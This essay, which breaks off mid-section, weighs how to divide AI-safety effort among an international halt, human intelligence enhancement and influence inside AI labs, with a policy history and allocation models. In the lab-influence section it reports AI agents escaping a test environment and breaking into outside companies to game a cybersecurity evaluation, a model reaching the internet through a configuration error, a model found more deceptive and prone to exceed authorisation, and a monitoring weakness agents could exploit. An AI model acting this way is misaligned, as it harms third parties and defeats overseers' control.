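# Dividing people and money among AI safety bets when the people involved disagree about the odds

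## The three bets and where each stands

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend and stay open to human correction. It matters most for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more capable than the best human minds, because people could hardly overrule a system that plans and persuades better than they do. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether anyone will know how to align it by the time it exists. Alignment pessimists think advanced AI will probably go catastrophically wrong unless someone stops its development or an unlikely solution succeeds.

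Pessimists usually argue both that alignment is hard and that little time is left. In *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a self-described pessimist was leaving alignment research after three and a half years to work for an international halt, because "there's not enough time left". The writer also held that useful progress currently takes a "special kind of genius". Plenty of people who know these arguments well do not accept them, and another commenter in the discussion listed where they disagree. They suspect that training can keep an AI correctable, at least up to a useful level of ability, and doubt that abilities will jump so suddenly that nobody can learn from weaker systems first. Some add that an AI with only a trace of kindness might leave humanity the solar system. The commenter claimed no more than about 75 percent confidence on any of these points.

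Someone who expects catastrophe by default has little to lose by trying a plan that will probably fail. A bet here is a line of work with a low chance of success, chosen because success would matter greatly. Most of the argument is about three bets. The halt bet is work towards an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The enhancement bet is work to raise human intelligence so that people can solve alignment. The lab-influence bet is work at AI companies, or closely with them, to make their decisions and systems safer.

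### The halt bet

Campaigners for a halt first have to win over enough voters and officials that a government can propose a ban without looking foolish. The United States and China must then agree on what to forbid, and bring in other countries that have the necessary chips. Inspectors need some way to check that nobody is training a forbidden system in secret. A halt only gives people more time, and a good outcome depends on how they use it. The hope in *Plan 1 and Plan 2* is to put humanity on a better course during the halt, so that it can build aligned superintelligence later.

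The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, is the best-known advocate. In March 2023 it published a letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). In October 2025 FLI issued a one-sentence statement: "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until most scientists agree that developers can keep such a system safe and under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first, alongside Steve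 Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. In polling cited in a comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5 percent were content with fast, unregulated development.

Broad support of this kind requires little of the supporter, and the people who would have to stop did not join in. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads FLI, offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies, and none signed.

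One objection came from an OpenAI employee, who replied to Tegmark online that the statement was too vague to turn into law, since superintelligence has no agreed definition, and who feared that a prohibition would push companies and nations to develop AI in secret. A different critic complained that advocates don't explain how to achieve the hard part, a treaty wider in scope than any now in force, at a time when Russia is at war in Europe and China threatens Taiwan. One answer in the same discussion was that a halt need not begin with law, since biologists held off from recombinant DNA research in 1975 by consensus alone. But those biologists were a small community with hardly any industry behind them. The critic's complaint about the treaty seems to me the main reason for doubt.

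The politics shifted somewhat in 2026, though mostly towards slowing down and managing accidents. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI as a company also backed the aim, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for a halt (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Still, a halt would need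 much the same tools, because a government has to be able to measure how fast a rival is training to verify that it has stopped.

Late in September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general and that the Chinese text says "AI", so the name doesn't show that the two governments have taken up the superintelligence that concerns the pessimists. On 29 September, days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

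Little of substance followed in the autumn. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* also quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Trump then met Xi Jinping. Bessent said the two agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

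That agreement restricts how armies use AI but leaves companies free to develop it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. In the same week, Washington tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. None of the 2026 agreements limits what an AI company may train. The halt bet now has a place where the two governments can talk, but it still lacks a government willing to propose a halt.

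### The enhancement bet

If alignment takes a kind of genius that hardly anyone has, one response is to make such people more common. Geneticists would have to learn enough about which genetic variants affect intelligence to predict it. Fertility researchers would then have to turn that knowledge into a safe way to raise intelligence substantially. The resulting children would have to grow up, and some of them would have to choose to work on alignment and solve what present researchers cannot.

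Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote this work, surveyed the possible methods in his 2024 post *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He considered methods including brain implants and gene editing in adults, and had the most confidence in germline engineering, which means changing or selecting the genes a child inherits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out the pessimists' case for a halt, also favour making people smarter during a halt.

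The simplest method, embryo selection, already exists. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) has several embryos tested and implants the one with the best genetic score. The expected gain is roughly the product of three numbers: how much siblings differ genetically in the trait, how well the score predicts those differences, and how far the best of *n* random draws is above the average. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the gain in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assuming a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings and a score that predicts the differences perfectly. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing one embryo in ten gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Choosing one in a hundred gains only 18.8 points, because each additional embryo adds less than the one before.

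Real scores are much weaker. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the scores then available would yield a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. Predictors have improved since. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that a US company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering couples a gain of more than six points, which is the company's own figure. A gain of six points does not produce the rare researchers the bet requires.

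Advocates therefore look to methods that repeat the selection. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells, they could breed several generations of embryos in a dish and select from each one. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten such generations could add up to 130 points, though diminishing returns would probably reduce the gain. The biology is at an early stage. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human egg cells with the nuclei of skin cells. After fertilisation about 9 percent grew for six days, to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, but they carried chromosomal errors. The team expected a clinical trial to be at least a decade away. Katsuhiko Hayashi, who pioneered the work in mice, told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that his laboratory was about seven years away from viable human eggs and sperm. Editing embryos directly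 also faces a legal barrier in the US, where Congress forbids the drug regulator to consider trials.

The main objection is time. A first trial is a decade away and a child needs two more decades to become a researcher, so the bet would produce results in the 2050s at the earliest. Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but when the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith made the case for it in 2023, getting hundreds of edits into enough brain cells was still an unsolved problem. For anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, the bet can therefore help only if AI development is halted first. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes a similar argument about a faster scheme, training the most gifted young people now alive, which would probably not finish in time either but would help by "needing less time after the ban". A commenter who thought raw talent necessary still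 wondered whether better training, a cheaper option, could lift a strong researcher to the required level. If it can, the case for enhancement is much weaker.

### The lab-influence bet

People worried about catastrophe can also join an AI company, or an outside organisation that the company allows to test its models. They find out how the models misbehave, and build monitoring and other safeguards. They use the evidence of misbehaviour to persuade managers to delay a dangerous training run or withhold a model. If the safeguards hold for long enough, the company can use AI systems, under close watch, to do much of the remaining alignment research.

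Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research, made a modest version of the case in his 2025 post *Ten people on the inside*. Even at a company that is in a hurry and mostly indifferent to the danger, a handful of concerned employees can install safeguards that need few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. People can agree with this without being hopeful. One commenter who replied to Tegmark had wanted to build AI "before someone evil" does, but gave that up on realising how hard alignment is. The commenter still works on ways for the racing companies not to kill everyone, because "I suspect camp B will fail". Camp B is Tegmark's name for the people who want to stop the race.

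The trouble is that employees can only advise the executives who make the decisions. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed a letter against loosening the limits on military use of AI, while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had refused. An employee of a top company told Tegmark that they would have signed the superintelligence statement if they hadn't feared the professional consequences. Companies can also withdraw their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause when safeguards fall short.

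OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best available evidence on the other side. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. It slowed development and suspended internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, steps mandated by its own preparedness framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

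More pauses followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. It was also delaying its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

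It is hard to tell how much of this the safety staff brought about. Most of the pauses followed a break-in or an escape, and a company with no safety team might also have stopped for two weeks, out of embarrassment or legal caution. The August slowdown is better evidence, because OpenAI had written the rule before it had the model. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model due for release in October, is better still, because no outside victim forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI shelved the release after internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to exceed what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

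A pessimist will answer that a shelved model still exists inside the company, and that repairing a test environment in 11 days is a long way from solving alignment. But in October METR and Redwood Research, outside evaluators with access to OpenAI's internal system, reported several weaknesses in it, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This record suggests that lab influence can catch particular dangers and delay particular products, but nobody has yet shown that it can hold a company back for as long as solving alignment might take.

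### Two camps, or two plans

The halt bet and the lab-influence bet draw on the same small community, which Tegmark proposed dividing into two camps in October 2025. In Tegmark (2025), *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says "don't race" because it thinks the result would be uncontrollable or would lead to tyranny or extinction. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which independent experts must approve before sale. Tegmark saw the statement on superintelligence as a convenient test of membership. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all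 signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but none of them signed this one.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, argues that the division is counterproductive. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Which plan a person works on depends largely on how likely they think a race is to end in disaster and how hard they think a halt is to get, so people who want the same outcome can choose different plans. Supporters of Plan 1 can be glad that somebody is preparing for its failure, while supporters of Plan 2 can agree that a halt would be safer but think it unrealistic. The post also claims that Plan 2 gets so much more money that extra effort on Plan 1 does more good, even judged by the views of people who place more hope in Plan 2. It adds that a plan can be worth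 supporting even if it is very unlikely to work. Its concern is that Tegmark's question would push sincere supporters of Plan 2 closer to people who rationalise racing for the sake of status, and so make a halt a partisan cause.

Commenters raised two objections to this. One saw a direct trade-off, because anyone who isn't trying to stop the race and believes their own side is more careful has a reason to race faster. Another thought the share of effort should depend more on how neglected a plan is than on how likely it is to succeed, since every serious possibility deserves some preparation. In a comment on Tegmark's post, a reader suggested a third group, C, made up of people who are deeply uncertain about both plans and work to ensure each gets enough resources. Someone replied that "C is fake" and later explained that almost nobody who claims that position acts on it closely enough to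 deserve funding for it.

That may be too harsh, but it points to a difficulty that remains even though the plans are compatible. A community can pursue a halt, enhancement and lab influence all at once, but a person has one career and usually joins the bet that looks best to them. If everyone does that, their separate opinions determine the portfolio (the division of the group's people and money among the bets), and no one chooses it as a whole. Should each person back the bet they rate highest, or should the group divide the work on purpose, even if that sends some people to a bet they would not have picked?

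## Estimating what one more person adds to each bet

Someone choosing between these bets can sometimes add more by working on the one less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain newcomer could raise lab influence's chance of success from 9.99 percent to 10 percent, or the chance of a halt from 3 percent to 3.05 percent. Lab influence is much more likely to succeed, but the newcomer adds five times as much by working on the halt.

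A bet's marginal value is how much one more person or dollar would raise the chance of a good outcome. Newcomers should choose between bets by marginal value because their decision affects only what they add, not the chance each bet has without them.

An estimate of what one more person adds needs two corrections. First, if an AI company would otherwise have hired someone nearly as careful, the newcomer adds only the difference between them. Second, successes differ in value, so an estimate should multiply the chance of a halt, for example, by the chance that people use the extra time well. The examples below give the chance of a good outcome in the end.

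### Neglect and the odds

One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* would divide effort by "neglectedness more than credence", where credence is the probability someone gives a bet. In the commenter's example, nobody is making even a small safety effort. Even someone who expects superintelligence to go catastrophically wrong should then want more of that effort, in case a small effort turns out to be enough. Credence would still shape the overall division.

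Neglected work is worth looking for because the first people to arrive take the easiest opportunities. For example, the first campaigner in a parliament can talk to lawmakers who have never heard of the problem, but few of those lawmakers are left by the time the hundredth campaigner arrives.

But neglect is only a clue to marginal value, and it can mislead. Suppose someone expects superintelligence in three years and sees no prospect of a halt. Hardly anyone works on germline engineering, but that gives this person no reason to start, because the children would not grow up in time even if twice as many geneticists worked on it. Low odds are no reason to join a bet if more work can't raise them. The commenter's claim holds only where more work would make a difference, and even then the size of that difference matters as well as the number of people already working on the bet.

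### How many people, and how much money

Nobody publishes a count of how many people work on each bet. The broadest staff count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other parts of the field, such as policy and advocacy. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives a rough count of safety staff at four companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, covers grants. On the halt side, the most detailed budget comes from ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk and campaigns for an international ban. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), by its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, sets out what the group would do with more money.

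| Bet | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | About 45 at four campaigning organisations in 2025 | No separate total; ControlAI is seeking $50 million a year |
| Enhancement | No count | $2–4 million planned for one funding round in 2026 |
| Lab influence | Between about 110 and 373 safety staff inside AI companies, plus some 60 at three outside evaluators | Companies' own spending is unpublished |

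The figure for the halt is the sum of the field analysis's entries for PauseAI, ControlAI, FLI and the advocacy staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Counting everyone in AI policy would give a far larger number, but most of the 500 non-technical staff work at research institutes and government bodies that do not campaign for a halt. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes the same distinction and criticizes much AI policy work for doing nothing about extinction.

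The sources disagree widely about how many people work on lab influence. Olson estimated about 373, or 3.4 percent of the four companies' workforce, with around 200 at OpenAI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists only 25 at OpenAI. Part of the gap must come from different definitions of safety work, and part from hiring between the two counts. A commenter on the analysis thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. Neither source has a category for enhancement, which would be hard to count because the geneticists and fertility researchers whose work matters most are mostly doing it for reasons other than AI safety.

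Funding is growing fast. The table in Manifund's bulletin adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and $1 billion of the 2026 figure is what the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has allocated to catastrophic risks in general. In 2025 Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building. By comparison, one campaign for a halt says it has yet to reach a budget of $50 million a year, so *Plan 1 and Plan 2* is probably right that far more money goes to preparing for a race than to stopping it.

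The only figure for enhancement comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, as of this year, Dustin Moskovitz. The fund planned to spend $2–4 million on "human self-enhancement and empowerment" and had not announced the grants by 1 November. The plan is weak evidence of what it will spend, because it expected another part of its 2026 grants to total $2–4 million and then recommended $31 million.

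### Twenty-seven people and three bets

In an invented example, a group of 27 people faces the three bets. If *n* people work on a bet, its chance of success is *a* · ln(1 + *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is a number that expresses how promising someone finds the bet. A bet with nobody on it has no chance, and each additional person raises the chance by less than the one before.

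One member of the group sets *a* at 0.03 for the halt and 0.01 for each of the others, so they think the halt is three times as promising at any given level of staffing. Even by these estimates, sending all 27 people to the halt isn't the best split. It gives 0.03 · ln 28, or 10.0 percent, but the twenty-seventh person adds only 0.11 percentage points, compared with the 0.69 they would add as the first person on enhancement.

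So the group should keep moving people for as long as a move raises the total. To find where that stops, take the slope of the curve, which is the marginal value of a little more work:

marginal value = *a* / (1 + *n*)

At the best division the marginal values are equal, because otherwise moving someone to the bet with the higher value would help. Equal values of *a* / (1 + *n*) mean that (1 + *n*) is proportional to *a*. With 27 people and three bets, the values of (1 + *n*) add up to 30. Dividing 30 in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 gives 18, 6 and 6, and subtracting one from each gives 17 people on the halt and 5 on each of the other bets. The bets' chances are then 8.7, 1.8 and 1.8 percent, about 12.25 percent in total.

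This person is as convinced of the halt as before and still wants ten of the 27 to work on something else. They can get this division only by deciding for everyone, because members with other values of *a* would each prefer a different one.

Adding the chances is an approximation, because it counts twice any future in which two bets both succeed. If the bets are independent, the exact chance that at least one succeeds is 11.9 percent, and 17, 5 and 5 is still the best division. The overlap hardly matters when the chances are this small, but it would matter if they were 40 or 50 percent.

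The formula also shows what is right in the commenter's claim about neglect. Staffing is in the denominator and *a* in the numerator, so twice as many people on a bet cancel out twice as much promise. In practice, whichever differs more between the bets matters more. By Olson's count, company safety staff outnumber halt campaigners by about eight to one, so on this curve a newcomer should choose lab influence only if they would give it an *a* more than eight times as high as the halt's. The lower count in the field analysis reduces the required multiple to between two and three. On either count, somebody who thinks the two bets about equally promising should work on the halt.

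However, a bet can be too unpromising to staff even when nobody is working on it. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth bet with an *a* of 0.001. Its first worker would add 0.07 points, while everyone already placed adds at least 0.17 where they are, so the group should leave the fourth bet empty.

### Why the returns might be logarithmic

The logarithm in this example comes from work on how to prioritise research. In *Part 4* of a series on the subject, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of resources in an area with many different problems tends to produce about the same benefit. He meant this as a good first approximation over a reasonable range.

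Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulty is spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single problem is worth vastly more than the rest. If ten problems take about one year of work each, ten take ten years and ten take a hundred, people who solve the easiest first will spend about 10 years of work on the first batch, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the last. Each batch brings roughly the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before it, so the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the work done.

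The result does not depend much on the order in which people choose problems. Cotton-Barratt got a similar curve for researchers who know in advance which problems have the best ratio of benefit to cost, and one not very different for researchers who know nothing and work on everything at once. In one spreadsheet test of the second case, he used 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Further work was worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units of effort as after 200, compared with the fifth that a logarithmic curve implies.

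Cotton-Barratt also looked for logarithmic returns in data. If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, output should rise in a straight line. He notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has done roughly that while spending grew exponentially, though he concedes that other causes may also be involved. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries.

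Where progress is visible, the law also gives a way to measure marginal value. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, spending on medical research rises by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy by six months a decade, so each 3 percent of extra spending adds about 0.6 months. The three bets have no comparable measure of progress. Nobody can observe progress toward a treaty that does not exist, so any value of *a* for it is a guess.

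Lab influence fits the assumptions quite well, because monitoring, security, testing and the rest are separate problems, and solving one is useful without the others. A halt does not fit, because it is a single result worth far more than any step towards it, which is the case Cotton-Barratt excludes. His earlier paper, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), covers a single problem of this kind. If the effort required could as easily be 20 years of work as 200 or 2,000, then each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving the problem. The expected benefit is again logarithmic, although the actual benefit comes all at once or never.

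A more serious difficulty is that the law breaks down in young fields, where returns may be higher. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields. Their number grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields but with the square root in young ones. The square root flattens more slowly, so crowding matters less. If returns follow square-root curves and the halt is still three times as promising as each alternative, the best division of the 27 people is 23 on the halt and 2 on each alternative.

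Grantmakers have used even flatter curves. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) treated returns to grants as logarithmic by default. For GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health, Open Philanthropy used a curve on which marginal value falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *n*)^0.375, assuming the (1 + *n*) in the paper's example stands for spending. On that curve, 26 of the 27 people should work on the halt. Switching from the logarithm to this curve moves nine people to a different bet without changing anyone's view of which bet is best. Two pessimists who agree about the odds can therefore disagree about the division because one of them expects a bet to become crowded sooner.

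### When a campaign needs a critical mass

In all these curves, the first worker adds the most. In a political campaign, later workers may add more than early ones. The first lawmaker to warn about superintelligence may look eccentric, but the fiftieth is much less likely to. Miotti and colleagues argue that the pressure has to come from many parts of society at once, since governments ignore a demand that seems to come from one small faction. They also list barriers, all of which a campaign must clear to get a halt. Among other things, the issue has to become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries, the governments that take it up have to understand what they are banning, and the resulting coalition has to include China or be strong enough to deter it.

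Returns then rise at first. If the halt's chance in the invented example instead grows with the square of the number of people on it, reaching 15 percent with all 27, the old division of 17, 5 and 5 yields 5.9 percent from the halt and 9.5 percent altogether. Sending everyone to the halt yields 15 percent, so spreading out is now a mistake. But whether to back the halt depends on how many others will, because a group of only ten people would get 2.1 percent by concentrating on it and 3.6 percent by dividing equally between the other two bets.

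This also shows how marginal value can mislead. On the new curve, the first person to join the halt adds 0.02 points, while the first person on either alternative adds 0.69. If each of the 27 considers only what they would add by joining next, none of them will start the campaign that would serve them all best. When returns rise, it is more useful to estimate what a whole team would add, though that estimate helps little until the team has agreed to form.

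ControlAI's own estimates for a halt campaign are a 10 percent chance of a ban on $50 million a year and a 30 percent chance on $500 million. Ten times the money for three times the chance is a diminishing return, so if the campaign has a critical mass, it would have to lie below $50 million. These estimates deserve little weight because, by the authors' own account, they were "produced mostly by gut feeling". In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a critic asked why the higher figure was 30 percent and not 3 or 0.3. One of the authors replied that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar figures. He had first assigned a probability to each barrier but did not multiply them, since a longer list of barriers lowers the product almost regardless of what is on it. That is a fair objection to multiplying the probabilities, but it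 doesn't provide a better method.

Evidence about the early part of the curve is firmer. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) found that about three advisers in the UK, who started with no contacts, won the support of 125 parliamentarians in sixteen months. In Canada, one employee with no policy background briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. When a commenter asked how the third, fourth and fifth people hired to brief the US Congress would do, someone from ControlAI expected them to do at least as well as the first had at the same stage, because they would inherit a tested pitch and a list of supporters to point to.

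That is believable for meetings. But those parliamentarians signed a statement in favor of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is much weaker than a ban, and they risk little by signing it. Support from backbenchers may grow faster with each new name and still be far from enough to make a government give up an economic and military advantage. The record is a good reason to think that the next few campaigners will be as productive as the last few at the work they do now, but it is very weak evidence about the chance of a treaty.

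### Bets that succeed or fail together

The chance that at least one bet succeeds also depends on whether the bets tend to succeed in the same circumstances. In another invented case, one bet has an 8 percent chance of success and two others have 5 percent each. If no two of them ever succeed together, the chance that at least one does is the sum, 18 percent. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 17.0 percent. If the smaller bets succeed only in futures where the largest does too, it is 8 percent, and the people working on the smaller bets add nothing to it.

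Pessimists have reason to suspect that their bets lean towards the last case. All three do better if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. A frightening accident could make governments more willing to sign a treaty and companies more willing to listen to their safety staff. And if alignment is harder than anyone supposes, both clever people and careful companies may fail. Backing several bets protects a group against failures that have separate causes, but a very short deadline is a cause of failure that all three share.

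Lab influence probably overlaps least with the halt, since it is meant for a world in which the race goes on. A person can estimate what it adds by asking how often the other bets fail in the futures where it succeeds. If it has a 5 percent chance of success, and three-fifths of that chance is in futures without a halt, it adds 3 percentage points to whatever the halt provides. The same correction applies to the marginal value of one more person, and the correction can easily matter more than a modest difference in the odds.

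Enhancement is different again, because many of its supporters think it can work only during a halt. Some also think a halt would be wasted unless it produced better researchers. For someone who believes both, a good outcome requires both bets to succeed, so its chance is the chance of a halt multiplied by the chance that enhancement works if a halt happens. On the logarithmic curves that is *a*₁ · *a*₂ · ln(1 + *n*₁) · ln(1 + *n*₂). The values of *a* multiply the whole expression and don't affect where it is greatest, so the best split of 27 people is 14 and 13, even if one bet is thirty times as promising as the other.

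## Choosing whose probabilities to use

Every calculation so far has used one person's odds. Suppose two pessimists, Ana and Ben, have to decide together how many people to send to the halt. Ana gives the halt a 1 percent chance of success and Ben gives it 20 percent, so Ben will want many times as many people on it as Ana. Each can act on their own view, defer to someone who seems to know better, or accept a number that combines both views.

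### When to defer

*Independent impressions* (Aird 2021) distinguishes two kinds of belief that people easily confuse. An independent impression is what someone would believe if they ignored the fact that others disagree. It can draw on other people's arguments, but not on the mere fact that a clever person holds a view. An all-things-considered belief also takes into account who holds which view. If Ben has heard Ana's reasons and still arrives at 20 percent, that is his independent impression. If Ana has spent ten years in arms control and Ben has not, his all-things-considered belief should probably be lower.

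Gregory Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer, meaning someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In his example, Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, his peer, is 40 percent sure, and they have heard all of each other's arguments. An outsider who knows only these two numbers has no reason to favour either person and should settle on 60 percent. Adam and Beatrice have no better reason to favour themselves, so they should do the same.

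The argument is stronger for larger groups because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If everyone's errors are independent, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so ten people's average has about a third of the error of one person's guess, and a hundred people's has a tenth. Lewis accepts that lone dissenters are sometimes right, but thinks they are wrong more often, and that hardly anyone can tell in advance whether they are one of the exceptions.

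The best reply is that Ben cannot pick out his peers without first taking a side. Lewis gives the example of the early 1940s, when experts on explosives would have denied that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew that it could. To choose the right experts, an outsider needed to understand that the question was really about physics. The same problem arises in choosing experts on the odds of a halt. Diplomats know how states negotiate treaties, AI researchers know what a treaty would have to forbid, and neither group has ever seen a government give up a technology this valuable. People also disagree about who is a good judge of alignment. In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a commenter observed that there is no consensus on what counts as a good record of understanding the subject, or even as a good critique.

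Lewis accepts that choosing experts can require much of the reasoning that modesty was meant to replace. Where the camps are deeply divided and nobody can tell which is better informed, he recommends having little confidence in any answer. This seems right for the three bets. Modesty gives Ben good reason not to act as though 20 percent were settled, but it does not show that the answer is 1 percent.

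The reason other people disagree also matters. A commenter on Aird's post distinguished between people who are unconcerned about a risk because they know an argument you haven't heard and people who have never thought about the risk. The fact that a minister has never considered a ban on superintelligence is weak evidence that a ban is impossible, though many such ministers make a ban harder to get.

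### Reporting one number and acting on another

If everybody defers, nobody contributes anything new. Aird therefore keeps track of both beliefs. He is willing to report his independent impression even when experts disagree with it, but he makes decisions on his all-things-considered belief. Lewis makes the same distinction between credence "by my lights" and credence "all things considered". Ben can honestly tell a meeting that he gives the halt a 20 percent chance while planning his own career on a 5 percent chance, provided he makes clear that the first is his independent impression and the second is his all-things-considered belief.

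Reporting the first number is meant to avoid information cascades, in which each person copies those who spoke earlier and the group becomes confident on very little evidence. Lewis shows how this happens even with three people. Adam says 80 percent. Beatrice's impression is 40, but she moves halfway toward Adam's number and says 60. Charlie's impression is 40, and he says 40. Their impressions average 53 percent, but the numbers they said average 60, because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. A commenter on Lewis's essay described an unpublished simulation in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight, each mixing their own observation with the average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

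It can be hard to keep the two beliefs apart. Another of Aird's commenters thought that they influence each other over time, and suggested that people who are mainly useful for their opinions should pay attention to direct evidence and partly ignore what others believe. That would make their opinions more useful to the group but less reliable for guiding their own decisions.

One commenter disagreed that careers should follow the all-things-considered belief. They argued that people understand their own view in more detail, so they notice sooner when a plan built on it is failing, and that people work harder on what they find convincing. Aird agreed with both points. The commenter also feared that a community acting on one shared belief would put too many people on whichever scenario that belief makes most likely. Aird replied that this need not happen if people keep track of how uncertain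 the shared belief is and spread their work accordingly. The commenter pointed out that this requires someone to know what everybody else is doing.

### Two ways to average

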